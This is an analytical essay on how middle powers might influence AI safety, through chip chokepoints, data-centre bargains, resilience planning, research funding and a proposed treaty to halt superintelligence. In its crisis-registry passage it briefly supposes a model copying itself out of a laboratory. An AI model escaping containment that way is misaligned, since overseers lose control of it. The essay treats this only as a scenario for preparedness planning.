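ASML is the only company that makes these lithography machines. The Dutch government has kept them from China since 2019, but it did so under American pressure. No government is publicly known to have withheld chips or equipment to make a developer's model safer.

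Two other disputes suggest the drawbacks of using this kind of power. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers and buying from elsewhere, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. This suggests that using this kind of power weakens it. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes basic chips in the Netherlands and elsewhere. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. This case suggests that retaliation can hit industries far from the original dispute.

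Withholding machines would also take a long time to affect a developer. If ASML stopped shipping, the first companies affected would be its customers, which are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. OpenAI would keep the chips it already had and could go on improving its training methods. Stopping memory shipments would work faster, but existing data centres would keep running.

Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain could use their position to try to halt AI development, but says that doing so would be "economically suicidal". He would rather they used such strengths to bargain. His *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* treats AI as a multiplier of a country's existing factories, research and armed forces. If AI triples industrial output and American industry starts at 100, the result is 300. Adding an ally whose industry starts at 40 raises the total to 420. To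 reach 420 alone, the United States would need AI that multiplied its output by 4.2. On this view, Washington has a reason to share its models with allies that have useful industries.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) also recommends finding such chokepoints. It judges middle powers' choices by how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict access, and a country with nothing to withhold will be in the worst position.

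The countries with the most supplies to withhold are also joining American supply-chain arrangements. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories to the US-led Pax Silica, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Membership may make the US government more willing to listen to them, but it would also make withholding supplies look like a betrayal.

A more modest demand might have fewer downsides. Chip suppliers could jointly ask for features that let inspectors confirm where an AI chip is and roughly what it is doing. These features would support a future agreement without stopping anyone's training now. But American companies such as Nvidia design most of these chips, so the suppliers would have to persuade them or the US government.

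### Data centres in exchange for access

Hosting a data centre gives a government control of the site's electricity and the kind of legal power Australia wants over developers. The United Arab Emirates is the best-known host. According to a February 2026 Chatham House paper, it was the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. It offered capital and energy, and got privileged access to American AI in return.

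In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht proposes that other countries make similar bargains. They would build data centres fast, offer the computing to American companies, and insist that any model sold in the United States also be sold to them. They would make these agreements directly with the companies, without involving the US government. A developer with expensive servers abroad would then have its own reason to lobby against a ban on foreign users.

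Such a bargain might not survive another order like the one the US issued in June 2026. Winter-Levy and colleagues report that the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but it isn't clear whether company lobbying influenced that decision.

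Access to models also does little for global safety by itself. If a contract brings the newest model to a country's hospitals, fraudsters there can use it too. To reduce wider risks, the host country would have to ask for other terms, such as protection of the model's weights from theft, prompt incident reports, and visits by qualified inspectors. A developer would probably accept these terms more readily for a site that only runs finished models than for one where it trains new ones, because it would have less to hide.

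The US government can refuse to license the chips if it dislikes the host's conditions. A host that wants AI development to slow down also works against that goal by building data centres, because each one adds to the computing power available.

### Preparing for attacks at home

Most of the measures described so far try to influence a developer or a superpower. A government needs no permission from either to work on resilience, which means limiting the damage once a dangerous model is in use.

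The 2017 WannaCry attack shows why this can help people elsewhere. The malicious code spread to more than 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England, until a researcher in Britain found a kill switch that slowed the attack in every country it had reached. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and organisations that had installed it were safe. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cybersecurity bodies and clarifying what behaviour states regard as unacceptable online.

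The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe use AI to defend its critical infrastructure and fund research into making open models safer to release. Countries can also guard against biological attacks. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers free software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Laboratories in any country can use it, regardless of which AI model an attacker has consulted.

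Leicht thinks middle powers may suffer from AI misuse early, because their governments are slow to prepare and their citizens are rich enough to be worth attacking. He also sees a political opportunity. If the US government becomes worried about misuse, it can regulate the models, but European governments cannot and will have to pay for defences. Many are already spending more on their armed forces, so they can present a project that protects hospitals or power grids as national defence.

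Countries still have poor incentives to invest in resilience. Mengesha describes it as a public good whose costs fall on a few while the benefits spread widely. Suppose it costs $10 million to find and fix the flaws in a widely used piece of free software, and the repair saves each of twenty countries $3 million in expected damage. The total benefit is $60 million, but a country paying alone loses $7 million. If four countries share the bill equally, each pays $2.5 million and comes out $0.5 million ahead, while the other sixteen benefit without paying. A small group can therefore have a selfish reason to act, though each member would gain more if others paid instead.

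There are some signs of such groups forming. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain promised in April to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds other middle powers increasingly aware that they need to cooperate, but neither this awareness nor the British promise amounts to a shared budget.

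Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but does nothing further for a while. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans stating what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and contradictions, such as a hospital network that plans to wait for instructions from a cloud company, which plans to wait for the government. A non-frontier nation could start with its own agencies and infrastructure operators, although it would struggle to make a foreign developer file a plan.

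Resilience works best against familiar harms such as cyberattacks and fraud. Even when well funded, it gives little protection against a system far more capable than the people defending against it. Mengesha agrees that prevention still matters most for the gravest risks.

### Paying for research

Safety research can be good value for a small country, because a useful method works no matter where it was published. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after its 2023 summit, is one joint project with published results. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that scientists from more than 30 countries contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises evidence about AI capabilities and risks, so a ministry with no specialists of its own can at least start from the same facts as everyone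 else.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. This saves other institutes from building their own and makes it easier to compare or repeat their results. The British institute's Alignment Project, whose partners include Canada's institute, private foundations and companies, funds work on keeping advanced AI under control. By February 2026 it had about £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, most of them too recent to judge.

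Astralis Foundation, a private funder, expected to give around $10 million in 2026 for work on what middle powers can do, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. That could pay for a lot of policy research or an early version of the verification device, but not for experiments at the scale of a frontier training run.

The main objection is that the people and equipment are elsewhere. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 percent of top AI research talent moves abroad, and a forecast that training a prominent model could cost $1 billion by 2027. In low-income countries, only 27 percent of people use the internet. A country loses out when a promising researcher it trained leaves for a company in San Francisco, but the world may still benefit if she works on safety there. Researchers who stay can still work on open-weight models.

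Developers can ignore published research. They are more likely to use a country's work if it funds tools that save them time, such as a reliable test or a cheap monitor, than if it funds methods that slow down their product.

### Should middle powers try to stop superintelligence?

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have made the most ambitious proposal. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, they argue that middle powers can't win an AI race and have no say in whether the winner keeps its systems under control. A country that sides with a superpower must hope that the superpower avoids catastrophe and then respects its allies, which they call the "Vassal's Wager".

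It instead proposes a treaty whose members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. A country that carried out forbidden AI research would face stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on these steps in advance and take them together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against a single member.

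The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of the world's GDP but only about 9 percent of its population. To meet the population requirement, they would need India or a group of countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and Ethiopia. The coalition would therefore depend on governments that have had little part in AI rule-making so far.

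The proposal rests on an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that access to AI will overwhelmingly decide which countries prevail, and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. If that is right, the coalition has to act early, because a superpower that believes victory is near may accept any economic loss. The case for such drastic measures is weaker if AI spreads more evenly, or if factories and energy limit what it can do.

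Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what stopping superintelligence would take, but he takes those requirements as evidence that it won't happen. Each member would gain a lot by making a separate deal with Washington, and the plan has no easy way out once it begins. Trade policy in 2025 supports him. When Trump threatened broad tariffs, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU each negotiated their own agreement. Governments might take human extinction more seriously than tariffs, but they would first have to come to believe, at about the same time, that the danger was real.

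He also thinks such campaigns harm the cause of AI safety because they make it look like a foreign attempt to control American companies and ask smaller countries to spend scarce influence on a global mission. He wants safety advocates to help these countries resist misuse, protect their economies and avoid conflicts over AI. His evidence that the campaigns damage the reputation of AI safety is mostly his own observation of politics, though the American administration's hostility to foreign technology rules is consistent with his view.

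Leicht is more open to hard bargaining than this suggests. In the June interview he describes a project in which the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would build their own frontier model. It would cost about $500 billion over four years, or a little under 0.4 percent of their combined output each year, and he expects every six months of delay to add $100 billion. The project would need around three million advanced American chips. The US government might refuse to supply them, in which case the members would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. He doubts any treasury would pay for the project. It would also create another frontier developer, which could make the race harder to stop.

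He is sceptical of a general pause because he thinks it would harm the United States far more than China. He sees more promise in a narrower ban on closed loops in which AI improves itself ever faster, since governments can do little to monitor them. He therefore disagrees with Conjecture and ControlAI partly about how much restraint anyone can obtain and who would have to ask for it.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House expect persuasion and pressure to achieve little until something goes badly wrong. They compare three past crises. The 2008 financial crash led to new international rules because it hurt all the major powers and because competent institutions already existed and could agree on what had happened. The WannaCry ransomware attack led countries to improve their own cyber defences. Covid-19 was far deadlier than WannaCry, but governments argued about its origin, distrusted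 experts and competed for vaccines, and they built little that would help with the next global emergency.

One proposal is to draft agreements now for governments to sign later. The precedent is an amendment on refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its text was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. The proposal would also give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and governments tested methods for shutting down an AI model. A small country can help with all of this at little cost. The proposal's weakness is that it needs a crisis bad enough to change minds but mild enough to leave governments in control. The incidents of summer 2026 were mild, and so far they have led mainly to national plans and inquiries.

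Okolo and Raji object that this debate leaves out most of the world. They argue that the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence even though most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America did not help write them. The African Union's 2024 strategy, written from a different starting point, includes environmental damage and threats to African values among its main categories of risk, alongside faulty systems and unemployment. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Okolo warns against relying on partnerships with large companies and prefers exchanges between countries with similar problems.

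At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the UN secretary-general argued that safety travels with the technology when countries align their tests and responsibilities. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, replies that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

Okolo and Raji are right about the exclusion, but taking part in international talks gives a country no control over a Californian developer. Some agreements depend more than others on how many countries join. The treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose could not take effect without populous, mostly poorer countries. A limit on training would also need many members, because a developer could otherwise build a data centre in a country that had not signed.

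| View | Source of influence | Timing | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Joint trade restrictions and sanctions | Before AI automates AI research | Members make separate deals, or a superpower accepts isolation |
| Leicht | Industry, chip supplies and data centres traded for access | Now, because the terms will get worse | The United States rebuilds the industries at home or cuts access anyway |
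| Wilkinson and colleagues | Draft agreements and trusted institutions | Preparation now, agreement after a crisis | The crisis comes too late or divides governments |
| Okolo and Raji | Participation, regional strategies and local expertise | Years of investment | Frontier countries make the important decisions elsewhere |

Leicht and the coalition's supporters both think that middle powers will lose more influence the longer they wait. The choice between their approaches is therefore urgent for the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which can bargain by withholding their part of the chip supply. Kenya and Chile have no chip supply to bargain with, but they can start on incident plans, cyber defence and shared research whichever side is right.
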